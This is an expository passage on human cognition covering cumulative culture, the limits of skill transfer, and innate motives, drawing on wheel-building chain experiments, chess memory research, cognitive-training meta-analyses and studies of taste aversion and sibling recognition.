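Two things determine the wheel's speed. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the axle, because this reduces its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning. It also starts faster when the top weight and the one on the downhill side are farther out than the others, because their weight helps tip it forward. But moving weights outwards increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest arrangement is a compromise.

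French university students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards they answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time to cover a metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The highest possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains had closed more than 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum. The average score for understanding hardly changed, from 4.60 out of 10 at the start to 4.47 at the end.

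In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding still barely changed. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better but the other one worse, perhaps because they stopped trying the arrangements that would have revealed it.

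These results show that a device can improve without a matching improvement in understanding, though not that the students searched blindly. Each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements, and students tended to put extra weight towards the top and the downhill side, where it helps. Derex and colleagues acknowledge that such intuitions sped up the improvement.

### Did understanding really stay the same?

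Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room* (2020), argue that theories of cumulative culture pay too little attention to technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects work and apply the lesson elsewhere. The wheel experiment seemed to contradict them, but Osiurak and his colleagues noticed a problem with the test, as he recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Besides the two wheels, each question offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time. This is plausible because the students scored below 5, the average for someone who ignored that option and guessed between the two wheels.

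Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that left out the misleading answer. They also tested people who had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the wheel experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Scores on the multiple-choice test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The researchers think the test was flawed because people practised building wheels but then had to compare them. They also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4. These grades rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended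 to build faster wheels.

Better theories do not prove that understanding made the wheels faster. Everyone after the first person in a chain received the previous person's theory and may have copied parts of it. Someone who inherits two fast wheels with weights near the axle can also describe the pattern without knowing why it works. Together, the three experiments suggest that people can improve a device they only partly understand, and that they often learn something by working with it.

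The task also leaves out much of what inventors do, so the experiments are evidence about how people refine a design, not how they invent one. Participants chose settings on a computer, and some did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. They could adjust the weights but could not add a spoke or replace the wheel with a sledge.

### Reasoning as part of learning

Learning from other people may itself require technical reasoning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes in *Imitation* that people in spaghetti-tower experiments improved as much when they saw only the previous group's tower as when they watched the group build it. Those who saw only the tower had no movements to copy, so they must have learned from the object. Copying a toolmaker's arm movements is also of limited use, because whether a blow sharpens a stone axe or shatters it depends on where and how hard the hammer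 lands. People today need hundreds of hours of practice to make the teardrop-shaped hand axes that are the earliest evidence of cumulative culture.

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets and concluded that teaching was useful but not essential. They suggest that people can often work out how a simple tool was made by looking at it, but that this is less plausible when the object gives few clues to its construction. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (2025) reports brain imaging evidence that the regions people use for technical reasoning become active when they watch someone make a tool or teach toolmaking. We would expect this activity if observers were working out how the tool is made, but it does not by itself prove that they need those regions to learn.

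### Cognitive gadgets

Boyd and colleagues focus mainly on how culture supplies tools, customs and beliefs. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that culture also builds the mental mechanisms with which people learn and think, changing "not only the grist but also the mills" of the mind. She takes as her model the specialised mechanism that people acquire when they learn to read. She thinks that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think and feel) are "cognitive gadgets" of the same kind.

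In Heyes's account, genes made humans friendlier than other apes, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at general learning and self-control. Children use these general abilities to develop specialised mechanisms from their experience with other people. Heyes agrees with evolutionary psychologists that adults have specialised mechanisms, but thinks most of the distinctively human ones come from culture.

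She tells the two origins apart by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain an ability. If they don't, the child probably inherited some of the information genetically. If they do, and the ability also varies with experiences that only a culture provides, culture is the more likely source.

Her most detailed case is imitation, by which she means copying how the parts of another person's body move relative to each other. This is difficult because a bow looks very different to the person bowing than to someone watching, and people can't see their own faces without a mirror. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial gestures, and Meltzoff inferred that people are born able to match their own bodies with other people's.

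Heyes thinks imitation can be explained by ordinary associative learning, the process by which a dog comes to connect a bell with food. When babies watch their own hands, they learn to connect the sight of each movement with the act of making it. They can't see their own faces, so to learn the same connections for facial expressions they need mirrors or adults who imitate them. Once they have enough of these connections, they can copy new sequences of movements. Someone who sees another person shimmy, for example, already connects the sight of a shoulder moving forward with the act of moving it, and only has to learn the order of the movements.

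Several findings fit this account. Children copy sounds and hand gestures before they copy facial expressions and whole-body movements, which they cannot easily observe in themselves. Dogs and chimpanzees can learn to imitate if people train them. *How to create a cultural species* (Nichols, Moll and Mackey, 2021) also reports that other researchers have failed to reproduce the findings about newborns.

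The evidence on imitation strongly supports Heyes's account but doesn't settle it. The trained animals show that learning can produce imitation, but children may acquire it differently. Children might also copy faces later simply because faces are harder to copy. Heyes accepts that a few connections, such as those for smiling and frowning, may be innate.

Her evidence on mindreading is weaker. According to Nichols, Moll and Mackey's *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* (2019), she compares it with reading print. Both develop slowly, use specialised parts of the brain and can be selectively impaired, as in autism and dyslexia. She infers that children learn mindreading from teaching too. But sight has all three features, and nobody has to teach children to see. A better argument is that people's skill at mindreading seems to vary with how much their society talks about the mind.

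Heyes attributes language to a general ability to process sequences, and denies that all languages share the structures an innate grammar would produce. Nativists such as Noam Chomsky and Pinker think children need inherited knowledge of grammar because they hear too little to work it out. Nicaraguan sign language gives each side some support. The deaf children who created it had very little to copy, so they seem to have contributed something of their own. But it grew richer over time, as we would expect if much of a language has to accumulate.

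Some researchers who agree that culture matters still think Heyes leaves out something distinctively human. Michael Tomasello argues that from about nine months infants share attention with another person, so that the two experience an object together, and that apes never do this. Nichols and colleagues complain that Heyes gives this ability only a minor role and relies on learning mechanisms that people share with pigeons and rats. Kevin Laland gives more weight to genes, because culture and genes can each affect how the other evolves.

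Chimpanzees raised in human homes imitate better than other chimpanzees but never learn a human language, which is a problem for any account that relies mainly on general learning and a rich culture. Heyes can answer that they lack the human improvements in attention, sociability and learning, but she then has to show that those improvements are enough to explain the difference, and nobody has yet done so. Nichols and colleagues call her position a "soft" anti-nativism because genes still supply the basis for every gadget.

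### Do science and engineering fit?

Some engineering resembles the wheel experiment. Engineers had been building steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, and the theory then helped them build better ones. Even in mathematics, people routinely use methods they can't justify. For example, many people who can do long division would struggle to explain why it works.

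Technology can also become so refined that individuals have little chance of improving it. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) reports a tournament between strategies for copying and improving behaviour. Blind copying tended to work well when earlier players had already greatly refined a behaviour. Similarly, hardly anyone today could design a new kind of car or phone as good as those in the shops.

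But selective copying alone could not have produced the first Moon landing. There was no earlier landing to copy, and each attempt was extremely expensive. If a rocket had just 20 features with 12 settings each, there would be 12²⁰ possible designs, or nearly four billion trillion. Engineers could build only a handful of them, so they needed theories to predict which would work.

Like the students in the wheel experiment, scientists inherit those theories from other people, but scientists have better ways to correct them. A student with a misleading theory had five attempts and could not consult the other chains. Scientists can compare rival theories, repeat each other's experiments and check a written argument line by line. *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit* (2021) describes mathematics as too complex for one person to have produced, and stresses the importance of representations outside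 the head. Written symbols let people keep and inspect far more steps of a proof than anyone could remember.

Science is therefore a form of cumulative culture in which understanding also accumulates. Individual reasoning contributes much more to science than to the Fijian taboos, but that reasoning starts from ideas, instruments and notations that other people have already improved.

### The reach of a population

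If people owe much of their competence to culture, human achievements are weaker evidence of what a single brain can do than they seem to be. Most people who know calculus could not make a working bow if they were stranded on King William Island, where Inuit hunters who had never heard of calculus made excellent ones. The two groups differ mainly in what other people had taught them.

The ability to solve problems so far beyond those of ancestral life belongs mostly to populations with a store of knowledge. They can lose some of that knowledge, as the Polar Inuit did when the people who knew how to make kayaks died. To use this knowledge, individuals have to be able to learn almost any part of what others know, recognise when something works better and sometimes work out why. A theory of the human mind still has to explain those abilities. It has to explain how a forager's brain could master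 one specialist's share of the work on a rocket and occasionally improve on it, but not how that brain could invent the whole rocket.

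## How far does a practised skill carry over to other tasks?

If practice strengthened the mind in general, mastering one specialist's job would make the next one easier. Many nineteenth-century teachers thought it did, and defended Latin and geometry as exercise for memory, attention and reasoning. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) and found that the benefits of practice were surprisingly narrow.

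### Shared elements

In one experiment, five people practised finding every word on a page that contained both an "e" and an "s". Before and after this training, they also looked for other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As. They improved much less on these tasks than on the practised one. Their accuracy rose most when the new pair was "s" and "p" or "e" and "r", each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Eight people who took three of the tests twice without training also got faster, so some of the trained group's improvement probably came from having seen the tests before.

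Another participant spent about 250 minutes marking verbs in English texts, which cut the time per page by 30% and halved the errors. The same person was hardly any faster at marking other parts of speech and made 50 errors instead of 15.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably helps with another only if the two have elements in common, such as looking for the same letter or moving the eyes in the same way. Their experiments were rough, as they said themselves, and involved only a few people. The idea of shared elements is also hard to test without knowing what people learn when they practise, because any two tasks have something in common. Later research on chess gave a more exact answer.

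### What a chess master remembers

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. Of about 25 pieces on the board, the master put an average of about 16 in the right place, the club player eight and the beginner four. But when the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

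The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember positions in chunks, which are groups of items stored as single units. For example, someone who recognises the BBC and the FBI can store the letters B, B, C, F, B, I as two items instead of six. If a master can keep about five chunks in mind, each containing four or five pieces, they can remember 20 pieces or more in five seconds.

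Stronger chess players keep a small advantage in recall even when the pieces are placed at random. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest players remembered random positions better than the weakest. A player rated 400 points above another, who should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, remembered roughly one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.

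The likely reason is that shuffled pieces sometimes form a familiar pattern by chance, and masters know far more patterns, by one estimate about 50,000. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields, including music and computer programming. Experts remembered random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. But after Sala and Gobet allowed for unpublished studies, the correlation between expertise and recall was only 0.29, so expertise accounted for about 8% of the differences in recall between people.

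Chunks can be specific to a single game. Chase and Ericsson's *Skill and Working Memory* (1982) describes an experiment with go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. Players saw one arrangement twice without realising it, because the experimenters had rotated it and swapped the colours. When players thought it came from a game of go, they remembered the patterns that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku, and the reverse was true when they thought it came from gomoku.

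Little evidence suggests that chess improves memory for anything else. Gobet and Simon cite a study from the 1920s in which top players outperformed other people on a range of psychological tests only when the material involved chess. Later researchers have found that stronger players tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, but this may be because people who reason well are more likely to become good at chess.

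### Seventy digits and six letters

Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported on S.F., a long-distance runner who practised this task for about 200 hours over 18 months and reached 70 digits. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) gives his span as 79 digits, and he eventually reached 82.

On the fifth day of practice, S.F. began turning groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits made no sense as a time, he used ages or dates, remembering 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3. This method alone would have limited him to about 28 digits, or seven groups of four. To remember more, he decided in advance how to divide each list into groups and how to arrange those groups within larger ones, then remembered each group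 by its place in that plan.

To test whether S.F. remembered digits by grouping them into running times, Chase and Ericsson varied the digits they gave him. When none of the digits could form running times, his span fell by about 20%, and when all of them could, it rose by more than 25%. After he had practised for three months, they gave him consonants instead, and he could remember only about six. He already had a way to keep groups in order that might have worked for letters too, but he had no quick way to make a group of consonants memorable. A second runner, D.D., learned the same system and reached 68 digits, but his memory for letters did not improve either.

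Only two people did this training, but the contrast between a tenfold gain and none is too large to be chance. The same short-term memory holds digits and letters, yet practice with one did not improve memory for the other. Like reading, S.F.'s system was a specialised skill that came from learning rather than from an evolved module, and it fits the library model easily.

### Training the mind in general

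Chess and digit lists are narrow tasks, but some courses aim to improve thinking in general. *Cognitive Training* applies the term "cognitive training" to any programme of demanding mental tasks meant to raise general ability. Working-memory exercises are a common example, and many schools have offered chess or music lessons partly for this purpose.

How well such courses appear to work depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose children who take chess lessons gain six points on a reasoning test, while children who carry on as usual gain three because they have seen the test before. The extra three points may not come from chess itself. Children who spend the same hours learning draughts from an equally enthusiastic teacher might also gain six, because they too feel special and try harder the second time. Researchers call the draughts group an active control group, and only a comparison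 with such a group can show whether chess made the difference.

In 2016 Sala and Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons and found moderate benefits, especially for mathematics. But no study had randomly assigned children to three groups, with one learning chess, one doing another new activity and one doing neither. For music lessons, Gilbert and Kim note in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (2026) that two meta-analyses found no significant far transfer once they accounted for study quality.

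The evidence on working memory training is more extensive. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) combined results from 2,375 children. Training improved performance on other memory tasks, more so when they resembled the exercises. Its effect on intelligence and school achievement was almost exactly zero in studies with active controls. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies of that commercial course and also found near-zero transfer to tasks unlike the exercises.

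In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses, including those on chess, music and video games. Far transfer was small at best, and disappeared when they accounted for placebo effects and unpublished studies.

Small studies help to explain why earlier results looked better. With 20 children in each of two groups, the averages must differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.1 standard deviations, a study of this size could find a significant benefit only if it overestimated the effect more than sixfold. If journals prefer positive results, most of the benefits they publish from such studies will be exaggerated.

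An average effect of zero may hide training courses that work for some people, but variation between studies is not enough to show this. *Cognitive Training* points out that results vary by chance from study to study even when the true effect is the same everywhere. Among the positive findings, *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* reports better self-control and uneven gains in mathematics, and suggests that exact calculation may benefit more than estimation because it relies more on working memory. This is plausible, but a single positive study is weak evidence against the pooled results.

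### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Selling vegetables and doing sums at school have more in common than chess and algebra, so we might expect practice at one to help with the other. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee, Spelke and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. All of them had been to school, and most still went. For comparison, the researchers also tested 471 children at nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

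Researchers posing as customers asked the working children for unusual amounts, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, so a customer paying with a 200-rupee note should get 163 rupees back. Most children worked this out in their heads.

The table gives the share of correct answers in one round of the study in Delhi, where the schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market. The sales figures include children who corrected a mistake on their second try.

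| Task | Children who work in markets | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales of two goods each | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Questions about imaginary sales | 76% | 96% |
| School subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| School division | 15% | 56% |

The schoolchildren did well on pretend sales because they had unlimited time and could use pen and paper. In a later round, with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of them gave the right change in the pretend market. The schoolchildren and the working children also heard a word problem about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables. Without paper, 36% of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

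Working children often broke a hard calculation into easy ones, for instance by treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many schoolchildren instead wrote 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s, or drew tally marks and counted them. The schoolchildren's methods can give the right answer, but they are too slow for a sale with several steps.

Nerves and lack of effort do not seem to explain the results. Encouraging the working children did not improve their answers to school problems, and offering the schoolchildren rewards did not improve theirs. But the researchers could not randomly assign children to work in markets, and the schoolchildren in the table had completed about one more year of school.

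The division between the two kinds of arithmetic was also less complete than the paper's title suggests. When asked for single additions and multiplications aloud, working children answered 72% correctly with a story and still answered 64% correctly without one. They did worse on subtraction and division. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because school problems led them to use school methods they had never mastered. School did teach them some abstract arithmetic, since working children who still attended did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but it made them no better at the word problem about the market.

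### When learning spreads

Schooling has broader effects than any one kind of practice. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data from more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. Some of the data came from reforms that kept children at school longer, so brighter pupils choosing to stay cannot fully explain the effect.

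These gains may not require improving the mind in general. Intelligence tests include vocabulary, arithmetic and sorting things into categories, all of which children practise at school. In an earlier study, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found that gains in particular skills explained the link between education and test scores better than a rise in g, the general factor in those scores, did. School also takes up many hundreds of hours a year, far more than a typical training course. But S.F. practised for more than 200 hours without improving his memory for letters, so the variety of what children learn probably matters as well as the time.

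Learning one school subject can help with another. In one trial, researchers tested a programme that taught reading through science and social studies. They randomly assigned 30 American schools to begin it in first grade or to teach as usual until third grade, when all pupils received it. Pupils who had taken the full programme also did better in mathematics 14 months after it ended, and Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounted for about half of this gain.

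The mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems. In one sample question, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday. A child who sees the word "more" and adds will get 2,130, while one who understands the sentence will subtract and get 372. Reading and these mathematics tests therefore both require understanding written sentences, which is the kind of shared element Thorndike and Woodworth described. The other half of the gain is still unexplained.

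In several early studies, teaching children the programming language Logo did not improve their reasoning. But a 2019 meta-analysis by Ronny Scherer and colleagues found that learning to program did improve other abilities on average, and that the benefit was larger for tasks close to programming.

People may also fail to use what they know because they do not notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a problem about a tumour. A doctor can destroy the tumour with rays, but rays that are strong enough will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Others first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 30% of them solved the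 tumour problem, and about 75% did so once the experimenters suggested that the story might help.

This is a problem for Pinker's proposal that people extend old ideas to new subjects because one event reminds them of another with the same abstract structure. Most of these students did not think of a story with the same structure that they had read only minutes earlier. People were more likely to be reminded when they had compared two such stories and described what the stories had in common. Pinker's account may therefore depend on teachers who point out the connection, or on a few people who happen to notice it and tell everyone else.

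A hint helps only people who already know the rest of the solution. The fortress story provides everything needed to solve the tumour problem except the rays, so a hint to use the story can be enough. But when Banerjee and colleagues suggested that working children think of abstract problems in familiar, concrete terms, the children's answers did not improve. By adolescence, they may have needed lessons connecting concrete and abstract arithmetic rather than just a reminder.

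### Learning each field afresh

A skill is most likely to help with a new task if the task contains something the person has already mastered and the person can tell that it does. Reading helps in many subjects because they use written text, which a reader recognises as something to read. Practice at memorising digits as running times is unlikely to help with a list of consonants, because the list contains nothing the person could recognise as a time.

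Most expertise is more like S.F.'s system than like reading. Chase and Ericsson describe the same pattern in programmers, electronics technicians and bridge players, who remember meaningful material from their own fields far better than novices do but lose most of this advantage when the material is scrambled. People seem able to build chunks in almost any subject, but the chunks are of little use outside that subject. People can therefore have a very general ability to learn without any one skill carrying over far to other tasks.

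Mastering new fields through practice is slow. *Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) reports that top performers in many fields have practised intensively for more than a decade. At that rate, someone with a forty-year working life could reach the top in at most four unrelated fields. A large population can cover thousands of fields at once if each has enough learners.

Experience in one field may still help people learn another faster, even if they start no better than anyone else. Thorndike and Woodworth raised this possibility but did not test it, and most later training studies have measured what people can do right after a course rather than how quickly they learn the next skill. Teaching does save time. S.F. had to invent his system, but the experimenters taught it to D.D., who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been at the same stage. Schools also save time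 by starting with reading and written numbers, which pupils can use in almost every later subject.

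## Are human motives more specialised than human reasoning?

Few people would spend ten years mastering a field unless they wanted something from it, such as money, respect or the pleasure of understanding. On one common view, people can reason flexibly about almost any subject, but their motives for doing so come from a limited set of innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward or aversion such as hunger, pain or loneliness.

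### Why people have no drive to maximise fitness

A desire to leave as many copies of one's genes as possible could in principle replace all other motives, but nobody can observe genetic fitness directly. A purely general learner would face the same obstacle. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, illustrate this with a simplified rule, which is to choose whatever leads to the most grandchildren by the end of one's life. Someone using this rule to decide whether to eat fruit or faeces couldn't live two lives that differ only in diet and count the grandchildren in each. Watching other people wouldn't solve the problem, because the results take two generations to appear and depend on everything else that happens to those people.

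Even a very useful habit would be almost impossible to recognise this way. In a stable population, people have an average of four grandchildren who survive to adulthood. Suppose a certain diet raises the average to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 4 between people. An observer would have to follow about 3,200 people on each diet before the expected difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a difference from chance. Natural selection can spread a taste for the better diet without anyone noticing its benefit. In a simple model where children always inherit the taste, it would spread from 1% of the population to 99% in about 380 generations.

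Selection therefore has to work through signs that people can detect at the time, such as the smell that makes faeces disgusting. Nothing smells bad in itself, and dung flies are attracted to the same smell. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, applies similar reasoning to the hypothesis that men find certain visible signs of fertility attractive. The hypothesis assumes that ancestral men differed heritably in this preference, and that those who had it left more offspring because of it. Such selection would produce an attraction to the signs themselves, whether or not a man wanted children.

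Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, add an argument based on David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People can learn from the world that a fruit contains sugar, but not that sugar is worth having. The same man may be one woman's husband and another's father, and nothing in his appearance determines which of them should desire him. People can learn to value the means to an end, but they need some ends to begin with.

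This argument establishes that some motives are innate, but not how many. Tooby and colleagues suggest counting two motives as separate when no single standard could produce both. Choosing food and choosing friends require different standards, for example, because flavour is no help in choosing friends and kindness is no help in choosing food. People don't need a special drive to walk, however, because walking gets them to other things they want. The test is sensible, but Tooby and colleagues propose a long list of drives, including separate ones for snakes, spiders and friendship, and each needs its own evidence.

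### What rats learn from feeling ill

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever a rat licked it. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. In later tests, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while those that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that a second experiment produced the same pattern with the taste and size of food pellets.

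A rat that associated every signal equally well with every harm would not have shown this pattern. But Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups, so illness might have made the rats wary of tastes in general, and shocks might have made them wary of lights and noises. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but soon wear off.

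They then ran an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced either a light or a taste, followed by either illness or a shock. The next day it received the other punishment, so every rat had experienced both. Several days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if a shock had followed it and the taste if illness had followed it. They learned nothing from the opposite pairings.

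This is strong evidence that rats have specialised ways of learning what to avoid, but not that they have a fixed list of bad foods, since no ancestral rat had ever tasted saccharin. The connection between illness and taste seems to be built in, but experience determines which tastes become unpleasant.

People also develop such aversions, and learning that the food was not to blame may not remove them. *Classical Conditioning* recounts how the psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He later learned that he had flu, but he still couldn't stand the sauce. He avoided it because it now tasted bad to him, not because he expected it to make him sick. Ilene Bernstein reported a similar effect in 1978 among children who had eaten an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that made them sick.

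### How people recognise siblings

Genes that make people help close relatives and avoid having sex with them can spread only if people have some way to recognise relatives. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed in *The architecture of human kin detection* that people use two signs to recognise siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn. A younger child could not have seen this with an older sibling, but can go by how long the two lived together while growing up.

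In studies involving more than 600 people, participants reported how much they helped a sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other siblings. People describing an older sibling tended to give more help and feel more disgust and disapproval the longer they had lived with that sibling. For people who had seen their mother caring for a younger sibling as a baby, how long they had lived together made no difference.

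In 128 reports about younger siblings, the correlation between having seen this care and helping was 0.32, or 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years spent together. The correlation between helping and years together fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for having seen the care. Among people describing older siblings, years together predicted most responses better than beliefs about genetic relatedness did, even for people who believed that their sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

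These correlations are modest, and children who live together longer may grow closer for many reasons. But ordinary closeness does not easily explain why the same two signs predict both helping and sexual disgust. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern for helping in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Seeing a father care for a newborn had no effect on helping.

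The best-known evidence on sexual aversion comes from unrelated children who grew up together. In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl as a future wife for their son. These couples later had fewer children and more divorces than other couples. Children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people from kibbutzim, few described aversion to their peers and some remembered being attracted to them. The effect of growing up together is probably real, but weaker or more variable than the early reports suggested.

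### Sweetness and hunger

Newborns relax their faces and suck when they taste something sweet, long before they could learn that sugar provides energy. Cats, whose ancestors ate almost nothing but meat, lack a working version of a gene for the sweet receptor and are indifferent to sugar. Saccharin still tastes sweet to people who know it provides no energy.

Hunger doesn't depend on taste alone. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested mice with a genetic change that left them unable to taste sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer a spout that provided sugar water, but not one that provided a calorie-free sweetener. Their bodies must have detected the energy after they swallowed it. A drive can therefore combine several signs, none of which measures fitness, and some of them can partly correct for errors in others.

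### A learning system and its drives

Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of how such drives work alongside flexible thinking. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain, learns from experience during an animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem contains the innate drives and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

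In this model, the steering subsystem responds to signals such as low energy or a sweet taste by producing reward or aversion. The learning subsystem learns to predict which situations and actions bring reward, and plans accordingly. A person can therefore use the same knowledge of a town to find lunch, visit a friend or escape from a fire.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports this division with recent maps of the cells in mouse brains. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko relate the number of neuron types, T, to the number of neurons, N, by a power law, T = cNᵃ, where c and a are constants. They report that a is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. If a were 0.2, a region with a hundred times as many neurons would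 have only about 2.5 times as many types, compared with about 250 times as many if a were 1.2.

Their explanation is that the cortex can learn about faces, music or mathematics with many copies of similar circuits, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs circuits of its own. But the variety of cells is indirect evidence about motives, because these deep regions also control breathing and swallowing. Experiments that stimulate particular groups of cells are more convincing. In rodents, such stimulation can produce thirst, itching, nausea or an urge to breathe.

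Circuits are similar across the cortex, which suggests a general method of learning, but what people learn with it can still be specialised. Readers develop a patch of cortex for words, and S.F.'s enormous memory for digits didn't extend to letters. The evidence for Byrnes's division therefore supports general learning more strongly than general reasoning.

### Motives that contain knowledge

Tooby and colleagues deny that motives and knowledge form separate systems. To fear snakes, an animal has to recognise them, judge their distance and treat a nearby snake as worse than a distant one. Tooby and colleagues conclude that evolution must have supplied some concepts along with the motives.

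Experiments with monkeys support part of this argument. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-raised monkeys with no fear of snakes learned to fear them by watching videos of other monkeys reacting fearfully to snakes. When the researchers edited the videos so that the monkeys seemed to be afraid of flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. Similarly, Tooby and colleagues note that children in American cities often fear snakes and the dark but rarely fear cars or stoves, which are more likely to hurt them.

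But the built-in knowledge may be very simple. Tooby and colleagues themselves suggest that one reliable cue may be enough to start a concept, which experience then fills in. Newly hatched chicks, for example, tend to approach anything shaped roughly like a head and neck, then learn what their own mother looks like. Byrnes's model allows for crude detectors of this kind in the steering subsystem.

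The objection does rule out a neutral reasoner that receives all its goals from elsewhere. Motives affect what people notice and learn, and the same estimate of kinship seems to influence both helping and disgust. People can therefore use general planning to pursue a motive that depends on specialised knowledge.

### Curiosity and a common scale of value

Curiosity is a more direct exception to the claim that drives are narrow. People can be curious about beetles, gossip or prime numbers, so a gap in their knowledge triggers it, whatever the subject. Chen and Macosko still count it as an innate drive. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell whether ideas fit together and feel dissatisfied when they don't. Reasoning may therefore extend to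 new subjects partly because an equally general motive drives it.

People also need a way to compare different rewards. Suppose a forager values honey at 9 and berries at 4, and can look for only one of them. If the forager is certain to find berries but has only a one in three chance of finding honey, looking for honey is worth 3 on average, so berries are the better choice. If the chance of finding honey rises to one in two, looking for it is worth 4.5, so honey is better. A forager who knew only that honey is better than berries could not tell when to switch. Tooby and colleagues infer that the brain must convert its many kinds of feeling into amounts on a single scale.

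Brain scans fit this inference. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity in an overlapping part of the frontal lobe tracked how much people valued money, snacks and trinkets. In 2020 Johnny Lau and colleagues found that people would risk electric shocks either to get food or to learn how a magic trick worked. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, was associated with accepting the risk in both cases.

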